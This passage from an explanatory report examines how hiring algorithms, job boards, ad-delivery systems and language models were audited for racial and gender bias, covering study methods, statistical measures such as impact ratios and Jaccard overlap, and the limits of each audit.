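The last column is the number of further applications the models would have recommended if they had recommended the group at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions. For Black applicants, this is about 7% of all their applications, much lower than 25.87%, because many people who applied to a flagged position were still recommended.

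The 25.87% is a share of Black applicants' applications, though two news reports on the study, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), describe it as a share of the applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position was higher, at 30.7%.

Gender gaps were rare, with adverse impact against women in only 17 positions and against men in one. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

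These results are surprising because pymetrics had a policy of testing every model before using it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports a summer 2020 audit of that process. The company paid for the audit and some of its staff were co-authors, but the auditors kept the final say over what they published. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. However, it tested models on a panel of past players, typically more than 10,000 people with equal proportions from each group, rather than on the people who would apply for the job.

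That may explain the discrepancy, because an impact ratio depends on the people assessed as well as on the model. The Black and white players on a general panel can differ from the Black and white applicants for, say, an analyst post at a bank, so a model could have a ratio of 0.85 on the panel and 0.75 on the applicants even if its code has no errors. pymetrics also checked its models against real applicants after deployment, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit those checks.

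The pymetrics study has no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, so it can't test equal opportunity. The researchers also don't know how each employer used the recommendations. Their findings are about adverse impact at one stage of hiring, in game-based tests from one company.

### Missing answers, small groups and overlapping groups

In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, partly because employers could decide whether to let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem, because they could not count affected people who hadn't stated their race and had to leave out positions with too few answers. This expectation is reasonable for the totals, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who answer differ from people who don't.

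Suppose 250 Black applicants apply for a job and 100 of them state their race. The tool recommends 50 of those 100 (50%) and 60% of white applicants, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.83. If it recommends 60 of the other 150, the true rate for Black applicants is 44% and the ratio is 0.73, assuming the rate for white applicants is right.

In small groups, large gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. If a tool recommends 120 of 200 white applicants and 6 of 15 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, but z is only about 1.5. Failing to find adverse impact in a position like this is not evidence that the tool is fair. The correction for multiple tests makes adverse impact even harder to detect. Without it, Bommasani and colleagues would have flagged 136 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82.

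Checking the two separately can miss bias against a combination of gender and race. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a tool selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, white people and Black people alike, yet white women and Black men have an impact ratio of 0.67. Wilson and colleagues left such combinations out of their audit by agreement with pymetrics.

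Bommasani and colleagues examined groups defined by both race and gender. Among applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The equivalent figure was 35.4% for Black men and 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole. But the pooled selection rate for Black women, 53.0%, was slightly higher than the 52.5% for all Black applicants. Part of the increase in adverse impact probably comes from the method. Splitting people into more and smaller groups tends to raise the selection rate of the most-selected group, partly by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

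### What the pymetrics models learned from

Each pymetrics model learned from two sets of game results. One came from people already doing the job, at least 50 current employees according to Bommasani and colleagues, and typically 50 to 100 high performers according to Wilson and colleagues. The other came from profiles in pymetrics' database. The model learned what distinguished the employees from the people in the database, and recommended applicants who played the games as the employees did.

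This is similar to the résumé scorer that rewards resemblance to past hires. If white people play some of the games a little differently on average, a mostly white set of employees could lead the model to favour white applicants. The model also learns from very few people. If 4% of a group of 50 employees were Black, it would have only two Black employees to learn from.

Nobody has shown that this is what happened, because the researchers had no data on the race of those employees. In the interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) asked the researchers about the source of the bias. Sarah Bana, one of them, said the workforces "likely aren't very diverse to begin with" and guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but stressed that the paper contains no causal evidence. Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, told Stanford University that they do not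 know what is causing the disparities.

A different explanation fits the results equally well. One of the games measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and Bana pointed out that risk aversion may look very different for someone at the poverty line. If the best performers in a job take more risks, a model could disadvantage poorer groups even if it learned from employees with the same racial mix as the applicants. Collecting data from more representative employees might then do little to reduce the bias.

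Wilson and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing the role of training data. They manipulated the employee data to see whether they could get a biased model past the company's checks. With some of their data sets, the software couldn't find a model that passed the four-fifths test, but with others it could. So the choice of employees can affect whether a model has adverse impact. But the data was artificial, so it can't show whether the employees that real clients chose had the same effect.

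The lack of outcome data for rejected applicants would be easier to fix. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they fare. An employer could then check whether the tool was rejecting people who would have done well, and whether it did so more often in one group.

### People whom every model rejected

When many employers buy from the same vendor, a person may be rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. The figure would be about 3% if each position independently rejected 42% of its applicants. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is also well above what independent decisions would produce, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

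Rejections are probably correlated across positions because the assessments overlap. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, and 42 models were in use at more than one company. The researchers asked pymetrics to run its models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people on 495 models. At least 52 models would have recommended each person. But people would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

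For comparison, the researchers used an earlier study that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, the number of applicants whom every company turned down matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because the fictitious applicants were about equally appealing by design, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and separate employers might well agree about who is weak. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people who failed everywhere would have been good at the jobs.

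*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) questions how strong the case is against many employers relying on one algorithm. Still, if a vendor's models share a racial bias, applying to other employers that use them protects an applicant less than it would if those employers used unrelated methods.

### Comparing like with like in French job recommendations

A paired audit compares two profiles designed to be alike, but real job seekers differ in many ways at once. A researcher who has only a company's records must therefore adjust for those differences statistically. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) does this for a job recommender developed with the French public employment service, which was not using it to recommend jobs at the time of the study. The system learned from 241,715 past hires in one region and did not receive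 job seekers' gender.

The raw gaps were considerable. Women's top recommended jobs paid 2.3% less than men's and had 2.9 fewer hours a week. They were also 41 percentage points less likely to be in occupations where women make up under 20% of job seekers. But women and men had also entered different search criteria. To separate the two, Bied and colleagues used this model:

Y = μ(Z) + τG + ε

Y is a feature of the recommended job, such as the logarithm of its pay. Z is the job seeker's search criteria and qualifications, including desired occupation, pay, hours and location. G is 1 for women and 0 for men, and ε is random variation. The function μ(Z) is the average Y for men with a given Z, so τ is the average difference in Y between women and men with the same search criteria and qualifications.

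They estimated τ with double machine learning, which predicts Y from Z and separately predicts from Z how likely the person is to be a woman. It then subtracts each prediction from the true value and measures how the two differences vary together. This works only if there are both women and men at each value of Z, so the researchers dropped people whose criteria made their gender almost certain. In the week they studied, that left 234,145 of 358,682 job seekers.

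After the adjustment, women's recommended jobs paid 0.4% less than men's, and the gap in male-dominated occupations fell to 3.3 points. Bied and colleagues report that 17% of the pay gap remains unexplained, which matches 0.4 divided by the original 2.3. However, the 2.3% gap is for all job seekers, while the 0.4% gap is for the smaller, comparable group. The raw gap in that group was 1.6%, so about a quarter of it remains.

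The system did not amplify the inequality in the hires it learned from. Among people who found work, the adjusted pay gap was 1.0% in the jobs they actually took and 0.5% in the jobs the system recommended, but this difference was not statistically significant. For male-dominated occupations, the gap was clearly smaller in the recommendations, at 5.8 points compared with 14.1. These results are consistent with the system having learned patterns from past hires, but the study did not test this by retraining it on different data.

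The study also shows a problem with treating the job a person got as the correct recommendation. That job was among the system's top 20 recommendations for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men, so by this measure, called recall, the system served women better. But women's recommendations matched their own stated criteria slightly less well than men's did. A system can have high recall by correctly predicting that women will end up in jobs they didn't really want.

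Bied and colleagues also trained a version that hid gender from the model's internal representations. The raw pay gap among people who had found work fell from 1.2% to 0.1%, and recall fell by 1.8 points for women and 1.3 for men. It is hard to know how much the lower recall hurts job seekers, because recall falls whenever recommendations depart from past hiring, including when they depart from its biases.

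The adjusted gaps depend on which variables are in Z. Including desired pay and occupation treats them as free choices. If some women ask for less because they expect employers to offer less, the adjustment removes the effect of that expectation and makes the system look fairer than it is. Leaving those criteria out would count real preferences, such as a wish for shorter hours, as bias. Researchers can't use statistics alone to decide which differences are legitimate, so anyone who reports an adjusted gap should list the variables they adjusted for and give the raw gap as well.

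## Testing job boards and job advertising from outside

The study of French job recommendations relied on the employment service's own records. Most job boards and advertising platforms don't release theirs, so researchers testing these systems have to act as ordinary customers. On a job board, they can register as job seekers and note which vacancies the board recommends. On an advertising platform, they can buy job ads and see who receives them. The cost of either method is modest. Ali and colleagues spent a little over $8,500 on their study of Facebook.

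### Identical job seekers on four Chinese boards

Zhang and Kuhn believe their audit of China's four largest job boards was the first outside test of job boards' recommendations. On each board they chose 35 job types, each a narrow combination of industry and occupation, such as administrative assistants in computer software. The job types included mostly female, mostly male and mixed ones, and ranged from junior to senior posts.

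For each job type in each of four cities, the researchers created four profiles: a man and a woman with three years of experience, and a man and a woman with thirteen. That made 560 profiles per board and 2,240 in total. The man and woman in each pair had the same education, current job, pay, desired job type and desired city. They differed only in name and in the gender field, which all four boards require.

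The researchers made both profiles in a pair public at the same moment and immediately saved the top 100 recommendations for each, before clicking on anything. The three rounds of applications began two weeks later. In each round, the researchers recorded how many times recruiters had viewed each profile and saved its top ten recommendations before and after applying. The experiment ran from July 2020 to April 2021 and produced 177,320 recommendations.

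Of the ads that a profile received, 87.6% also went to its partner. The table shows how the men's and women's ads differed, first among the ads that only one of the pair received and then across all the ads.

| | Ads that only one of the pair received | All recommended ads |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.54% higher for men | 0.2% higher for men |
| Experience requested | 7.19% more for men | 0.9% more for men |
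| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations more for women | 0.07 more for women |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations more for men | 0.02 more for men |

Men's ads were also about 1% more likely to come from firms with over 1,000 workers. There was no clear gap in the education employers requested.

The two columns show why the study seems to have two different headline results. Zhang and Kuhn reported a gap of 0.58 standard deviations in stereotypically female content in the abstract of an August 2024 version, but 0.07 in the abstract of the November 2025 version. Both figures come from the same experiment, so the drop doesn't mean that the bias shrank. The earlier figure covers only the 12.4% of ads that went to just one of the pair. The later figure also includes the shared ads, which are identical for men and women, so the gap is multiplied by roughly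 0.124 (0.576 × 0.124 ≈ 0.07). The 0.07 is the right measure of how different a woman's list is from a man's, while the 0.58 measures how stereotyped the differences are.

To measure stereotypes, the researchers took the 172 words and phrases that appeared most often in the ads and checked each against four outside sources: published word lists, a survey on the crowdwork site MTurk, a survey on a Chinese platform, and ChatGPT's answers. A word's female score was the number of sources that linked it to women, minus the number that disagreed. "Patient" and "assist" scored the maximum of four, and so did "leadership" and "night work" on the male scale. The researchers scored each ad by adding up the scores of its words.

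Ads shown only to women more often mentioned regular hours, maternity leave and physical appearance, while ads shown only to men more often mentioned overtime, long travel and company stock. None of the profiles had stated a preference about hours or travel, so the boards were in effect using gender to guess. Zhang and Kuhn point out that this helps women with typical preferences and makes the search harder for everyone else.

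The gaps are small partly because both profiles in a pair listed the same narrow type of job, so the boards had little room to steer a woman towards a different occupation. The audit therefore provides little evidence about someone who registers with a vague request and lets the board suggest occupations. The experiment is also more than five years old, and the boards may have changed their software since.

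### Where the differences came from

The order of the steps allowed Zhang and Kuhn to separate three possible causes. The first lists could reflect only the content of the profiles, and the gaps had already appeared in them. Among ads in these lists that only one of the pair received, the gap in female content was 95% as large as in the whole experiment. The gaps in experience and firm size were about the same as later, but the pay gap was too small at this stage to rule out chance.

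Recruiters had two weeks to find the profiles before the next login, and no job applications had been submitted yet. The share of top-ten ads shown to only one profile in a pair rose from 9.7% to 12.2%, the largest increase at any step. Pairs that recruiters had viewed more often also had larger gaps in female content later, and views of the women's profiles accounted for this. Perhaps recruiters for jobs with flexible hours opened more of the women's profiles, and the boards then recommended those jobs to the women. The evidence is only suggestive, because a shortage of workers in some occupations could produce both more views and more varied recommendations. The rise in the female content gap during those two weeks was also not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

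The profiles' own applications could affect the recommendations only after they had applied for their first ten jobs. Comparing the lists just before and just after applying isolates this effect, since recruiters could hardly react within a few seconds. The men's and women's lists differed more after applying, but none of the gaps in job characteristics grew significantly. The gap in female content grew over the following weeks. Zhang and Kuhn take this as a sign in the 2025 version that past applications shaped the recommendations, whereas in the 2024 version they had found essentially no evidence of such an effect. Recruiters' reactions could also explain some of the growth.

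The first set of recommendations also shows that the boards were using gender directly. Identical profiles can get different lists by chance, for instance because a board spreads applicants across vacancies, but chance would not explain why ads calling for patience consistently went to women and ads calling for experience to men. The profiles differed only in the gender field and the name, so the software must have used at least one of them. The experiment can't strictly separate their effects, but Zhang and Kuhn think the software is much more likely to have used the field, because it is precise, every profile has one, and Chinese rules don't explicitly forbid matching software from using it.

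This is a different fault from skewed training data. If the software had received no sign of gender, it would have given the two profiles the same recommendations on average, however skewed the boards' past records were. Amazon's résumé tool picked up gender from words such as "women's", which the test profiles did not contain. Deleting the gender field would therefore be a sensible first correction on these boards, although real profiles would still contain proxies for gender.

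Skewed data may still have played a part. The audit shows how gender entered the calculation but can't show where the link between "woman" and "patient" came from. Possible sources include past applications, general text or a hand-written rule.

### How an ad for everyone can reach mostly men

Job advertising adds a complication, because a job ad competes with ads for shoes and holidays. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to pick the winner of each auction:

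total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set a budget and let the platform bid for them.

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click for an ad aimed at all adults, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, showing the ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 5 cents for everybody, the job ad wins every auction for men and loses every one for women. Real auctions are less extreme because predictions and rivals vary between users, but a modest difference in predicted clicks can still produce a very unequal audience, even if the predictions are accurate and the employer wanted to reach everyone.

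Prices can have the same effect even when predicted clicks are equal. If the platform expects 2.5% of both groups to click, the job ad is worth 5 cents for everyone. If rival ads are worth 4 cents for men and 6 cents for women, the job ad still reaches only men. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of advertising to small business owners, cites a well-known example from Lambrecht and Tucker, whose ad for careers in science and technology was meant to be gender-neutral but reached more men because women were more expensive to reach.

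Ali and colleagues tested how an ad's budget affects who sees it on Facebook by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. An employer that spends little may therefore reach fewer women than men without knowing it.

The content of the ad mattered much more. With the same budget and target audience, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures about six and a half hours into a run, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had stayed about the same.

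This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself, without waiting to see how users responded. To check, the researchers made 98% transparent versions of ten pictures. These looked like blank white squares to people, but the files still contained the images. Across all US users, the invisible versions of stereotypically male pictures reached an audience that was roughly 60% men, compared with about 45% for the invisible versions of stereotypically female ones. The visible versions produced almost the same split.

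Users couldn't see the pictures and so couldn't have reacted to them, which means this skew must have come from something already in the system before the ads ran. The obvious candidate is a model trained on earlier users' clicks. That explanation fits what Facebook has said about predicting relevance, but the experiment did not test it.

### Eleven jobs and one audience

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job to a single audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. They ran five versions of the ad for each job, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or nobody. All the ads linked to real listings.

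Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown of an ad's viewers by gender but not by race, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They selected white voters from some parts of the state, including Raleigh, and Black voters from others, including Charlotte, then inferred viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported.

Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. Ads for janitor jobs were shown mostly to women and mostly to Black users. All the ads competed with the same advertisers for the same people, so that competition can't explain why the share of men and women differed from job to job.

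The result on race is a little weaker than the result on gender. Race and region were the same variable in the job experiment, so greater interest in forestry around Raleigh would have looked like a racial difference. To check for this problem in a set of housing ads, the researchers ran each ad a second time with the regions swapped and still found racial skew, but they did not do this for the job ads.

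A platform could also defend the gender results by pointing out that more men than women have worked as lumberjacks, so an algorithm that sent the ad to experienced people would reach mostly men too. US law allows some preferences for genuine job qualifications, and this experiment couldn't separate such preferences from stereotyping.

### Separating skew from qualifications

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* answered this defence by comparing job ads for Domino's and Instacart drivers, along with two similar pairs of ads.

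| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers were men) | Instacart (over half of drivers were women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff were women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff were women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women held 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women held 62% of such jobs in jewellery shops) |

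The two ads in each pair ran at the same time, targeted the same audience, and used neutral wording and pictures. The share of qualified people and the number of women online were therefore the same for both. If the platform considered only qualifications, women should have made up about the same share of the people shown each ad. The researchers tested the difference with a z-test like the one for selection rates and repeated each comparison on three separate audiences.

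In February 2021, Facebook delivered the ads unequally in all nine comparisons, and each time the skew matched the gender makeup of the existing workforce. More women saw the Instacart, Netflix and Reeds ads, and more men saw the Domino's, Nvidia and Leith ads. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and it was barely significant. Even with no real skew, nine tests at the usual 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so this is weak evidence of skew.

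Those ads used an objective that has the platform look for people likely to act, for example by applying. The researchers repeated the Facebook test with the more neutral "reach" objective, which has the platform try to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps were smaller, so an employer's choice of objective can make the skew worse, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job still showed significant skew.

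The pairs may not have been matched in every way that matters. Zhang and Kuhn think that audits of this type have little control over the qualifications of the people who see the ads, and they note that this one treats selling jewellery and selling cars as needing the same skills. The figure for Domino's drivers also came from a UK pay report, while the ads ran in North Carolina. Women may also have been more likely to click on the Instacart ad, in which case Facebook's predictions were correct. The researchers who ran the audit respond that a difference in clicks is not a difference in qualifications, so it doesn't justify hiding a job from people who could do it.

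Both platforms used auctions and predicted engagement, so neither feature makes skew of this size inevitable. The audit can't show why LinkedIn did better. LinkedIn may have trained its system on different records, given clicks less weight or had fewer consumer ads competing for women's attention.

### Global Witness's tests in six countries

The campaigning organisation Global Witness first tested Facebook's job ads in the UK in 2021. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings.

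Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes a larger set of tests in France and the Netherlands, with further ads in India, Ireland, South Africa and the UK. In the French and Dutch tests, Global Witness restricted the audience only to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. It chose the objective of showing ads to the people most likely to click through to a website, and let the algorithm decide who those people were. According to the Curaçao Chronicle, the Dutch test used nine gender-neutral ads that linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed.

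Across the six countries, men were 90.9% of the people who saw the mechanic ad and women were 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ad, according to Ekklesia, a UK website that carried the organisation's announcement. In the Netherlands, women were 97% of those who saw a receptionist ad, and men were 79% of those who saw a chef ad. In France, men were 12% of those who saw a psychologist ad, and women were a quarter of those who saw a pilot ad.

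The pattern varied by country. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that women were 39% of the people who saw the psychologist ad in India, but the majority in Europe and South Africa. The pilot ad had a fairly balanced audience in South Africa. Different stereotypes in each country's click data or differences in who uses Facebook could explain this variation. For example, if women made up only a quarter of the users online, an audience that was 39% women would be skewed towards women.

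But the mix of users can't explain the largest gaps. In the UK, 96% of the people who saw one ad were men and 95% of those who saw another were women, though both ads were open to the same adult population. The tests' main weakness is that they compared different occupations, so they have the same problem with qualifications as the lumberjack ads. They are useful because they repeated the earlier US result with real vacancies and in more countries.

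In response to the 2023 tests, Meta said, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." It added that it restricts the targeting of job ads and works with academics and human rights groups on fairness. This did not address Global Witness's complaint, which was about what the platform did with ads that Global Witness had not targeted by gender.

Meta also didn't answer CNN's questions about how it trained the algorithm, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The complaints that followed led to rulings against Meta by the Dutch human rights institute and, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, its French counterpart. According to the Dutch ruling, Meta's Irish company had acknowledged that a user's gender could be part of the algorithm. So on Facebook,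 as on the Chinese boards, gender may have been a direct input as well as something the system could infer from behaviour.

### A newer test of skew by race

Meta has since changed how it delivers some ads in the US. After a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice over housing ads, it built a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an ad's bids while it is running if the audience drifts too far from the people who were eligible to see it. Meta later extended the system voluntarily to ads for jobs and credit. It measures the drift as:

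variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of actual impressions|

An impression is one showing of an ad. If women would receive 50% of an ad's impressions based on the eligible audience but actually receive 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. Meta uses the gender people state on their accounts and estimates their race from surname and postcode. Under the settlement, at least 81% of housing ads with 1,000 or more impressions must have a racial variance of 10% or less.

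Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ad with and without it. To switch it on, they declared ads for other products to be housing ads. One ad promoted a hair product that they expected Facebook to show mainly to Black women. They ran each version on three audiences with equal numbers of Black and white voters, and again inferred race from location.

When the researchers ran the hair ad without declaring a category, Black users received 60–65% of its impressions. When they declared it a housing ad, the share was 43–44%, close to their estimate of 42% for the eligible audience. When they declared it a job ad or a credit ad, the share was still 55–60%. That is a variance of at least 13%, which is above the settlement's limit for housing and not much better than the result with no correction.

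The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated the 42% by averaging the results of the ads for which the system was on, assuming that it worked. This almost guarantees that the housing ads look close to the target. But the comparison between declarations doesn't depend on the estimate. The same ad reached a clearly different audience when its label changed from housing to employment.

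In these runs, the correction was much weaker when the hair ad had an employment label. The ad was not a real job ad, though, and a job ad might start with less skew. Separate results for employment ads are needed to judge whether the settlement solved the problem for US job ads.

The experiments also suggest that checking only gender would have missed most of the problem. Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 runs across six ads, including ones for universities and insurance, while gender variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18. *Into the Unknown*, published in May 2026, examines skew in a live ad campaign, but that campaign offered resources to small business owners, so it doesn't update the results for job ads.

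### What outside audits cannot see

None of these auditors saw any training data. A job board trained on stereotyped applications could produce the same lists as one with a handwritten rule that sends certain ads to women. On Facebook, a skewed audience could come from past clicks, a gender field or both. An outsider can change the profile, the picture or the budget, but can't retrain the model on different records to see whether the skew disappears.

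Auditors also know little about the real people involved. Zhang and Kuhn avoided the problem by inventing their job seekers, so their results apply to people who are identical on paper. The ad studies reached real users through voter records, which contain no employment history, so the researchers who compared Facebook with LinkedIn couldn't test equal opportunity. LinkedIn also doesn't report gender to advertisers, and it withholds locations where two or fewer people saw an ad. In one set of runs, the researchers therefore couldn't assign between 31% and 44% of impressions to either gender.

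Outside tests also mostly cannot show what happened after people saw the ads. Seeing an ad does not mean getting the job, and a woman who misses a vacancy on Facebook may find it on Indeed. The 0.2% pay gap on the Chinese boards is a difference in advertised pay, and the effect on women's earnings could be larger or smaller. Zhang and Kuhn also point out that if women and men see different jobs, they will apply for different jobs, and a researcher who looks only at the applications may conclude that they wanted different things.

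Official oversight doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. The outside reviewer that checks Meta's compliance with the housing settlement relies on impression counts that Meta supplies. It has no access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run its own test ads.

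## Testing the jobs and pay that language models suggest

Researchers can test a chatbot's career advice much as Zhang and Kuhn tested Chinese job boards, by inventing people who differ only in a sign of gender or race. Chatbots are easier to test in one way, because each request can start a new conversation, so earlier applications can't affect later answers. The main difficulty is that a language model often gives different answers to the same question.

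### Comparing answers with repeated requests

The tester writes a résumé and sends it to the model in separate requests, changing only one detail, such as whether the name and pronouns are a man's or a woman's. For pay, the result is the average counterfactual difference, which in this example is the average of the man's suggested pay minus the woman's.

Job lists need a different measure. The Jaccard index is the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles on either:

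J(A, B) = titles on both lists / titles on at least one list

Suppose a model suggests accountant, auditor, bookkeeper, financial analyst and finance manager for a man. For a woman with the same record, it suggests accountant, auditor, bookkeeper, payroll clerk and office manager. The lists share three of their seven distinct titles, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 3/7, or 0.43. J ranges from 0 for lists with no titles in common to 1 for identical lists.

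Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so an overlap of 0.43 could occur without any bias. If the tester asked for the man's list again, the second list might also share only three titles with the first. Testers therefore need to send identical requests twice and use the overlap between the two lists as a baseline. Random variation matters less for pay because it raises some estimates and lowers others, so it mostly cancels out over many records. In job lists, it pushes the overlap below 1 however many records the tester uses.

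In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) compared 208 job lists that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, produced for eight résumés. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between the top five job titles in two answers to the same request, which averaged 0.517. The overlap between a man's list and a woman's averaged 0.527. Changing the gender therefore made no more difference than repeating the request, at least for this model and these few résumés.

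If the tester turns off the model's randomness, repeated requests may return nearly identical lists, so the effect of any name change could look important. Replacing the name with another of the same gender would then give a fairer baseline. The Jaccard index also doesn't measure whether one list is worse than the other, so testers need to compare the pay or seniority of the jobs as well.

### Early tests of nationality, names and dialect

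Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs and salaries for a friend who had just lost a job in the US. They called the friend "he" or "she" and mentioned that the friend might have to return to a named country. They sent each of three wordings of the question 50 times for every combination of gender and country.

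Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often for women, and trades such as plumbing more often for men. In two of the three wordings, under 15% of ChatGPT's answers for Mexicans included software or quality engineering jobs, compared with over 90% for every other nationality. The median salary was about $30,000 for Mexicans and at least $85,000 for every other nationality.

However, when the question mentioned no country, the medians were also low, at $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. That version also left out several other details, including the possibility of having to leave the US. The test shows that ChatGPT treated Mexicans differently from the other nationalities, but not whether it lowered the figures for Mexicans or raised them for everyone else.

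*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether first names affect the salaries that language models recommend. The researchers took 560 of the online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, removed the gendered language, and paired each one with 320 first names. They then asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary. The average recommended salaries for men's and women's names differed by up to 1.8%, usually in men's favour, and gaps between groups defined by both race and gender reached 5%.

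GPT-3.5 recommended lower pay for white women than for white men in 19 of 28 occupations and higher pay in none. But it recommended higher pay for Black men than for white men in 16 occupations and lower pay in only one. Both models tended to prefer women's names when choosing whom to hire from a list, so pay and hiring need separate tests.

A user's writing can reveal their background even if they give no name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, and translations of them into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They also tested unrelated tweets in each dialect. In both tests, they measured the probability each model assigned to the writer having a particular occupation, using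 prompts that did not mention race.

The models linked African American English more with cooks, soldiers and guards, and standard English more with psychologists, professors and economists. Occupations more strongly linked with African American English tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing other irregularities suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the stereotypes.

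When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them only with positive traits. A tester who varied only a stated race could therefore have missed the models' dialect bias. The models in this study are now old (the newest is a 2023 version of GPT-4), and they judged people from tweets instead of employment records. Still, people usually ask chatbots for advice in their own words, so tests of newer models should include dialect.

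### Country and gender in three languages

Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, extended the laid-off friend test to 25 countries, four sets of pronouns, and questions in English, Spanish and German. They sent 300,000 requests to five models from the Llama family and sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories.

Some models that looked fairly balanced on gender or country alone still treated some combinations of the two differently. Llama 3 and Latxa, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Basque text, often suggested low-status, stereotypically female jobs for women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco. The two models tested in English, German and Spanish gave the most balanced answers to Spanish questions.

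The version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions gave the most balanced answers. This suggests that post-training can reduce such differences, but chance may explain part of the result, because small samples look uneven even when a model is unbiased. In English, the original Llama 3 produced only 7,837 job suggestions, or about 14 for each combination of 25 countries and 22 categories. The instruction-trained version produced 281,124, or about 511 per combination.

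The study used an even split across groups and occupations as its reference. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the right ideal, since a society may not need as many architects as teachers. They also note that a good answer might be to ask about the friend's qualifications before suggesting anything.

### One résumé in twelve versions

Keita and colleagues published a much larger test in November 2026. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public data set and made twelve versions of each, with a man's and a woman's version for white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American applicants. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Each version had a name, a title such as "Mrs." or "Mr.", pronouns, and a line about memberships, experience or languages associated with the group. They also added stereotyped descriptions, such as "empathetic"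 for women and "decisive" for men.

Five models processed every version in two roles, first as a regular recruiter who worked under time pressure and had no training in reducing bias, and then as a senior human resources expert with training in ethics or fairness. For each version and role, a model received three requests for a salary estimate, one for ten suitable jobs and one for a short recommendation. The total was 1,490,400 planned requests.

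When the models were told to consider the entire profile, the men's versions had the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or from $756 to $2,715. It also favoured men in all 48 ways the researchers analysed the data, and in all six racial and ethnic groups. But the gendered descriptions were the same across those groups, so the six results don't independently confirm one another.

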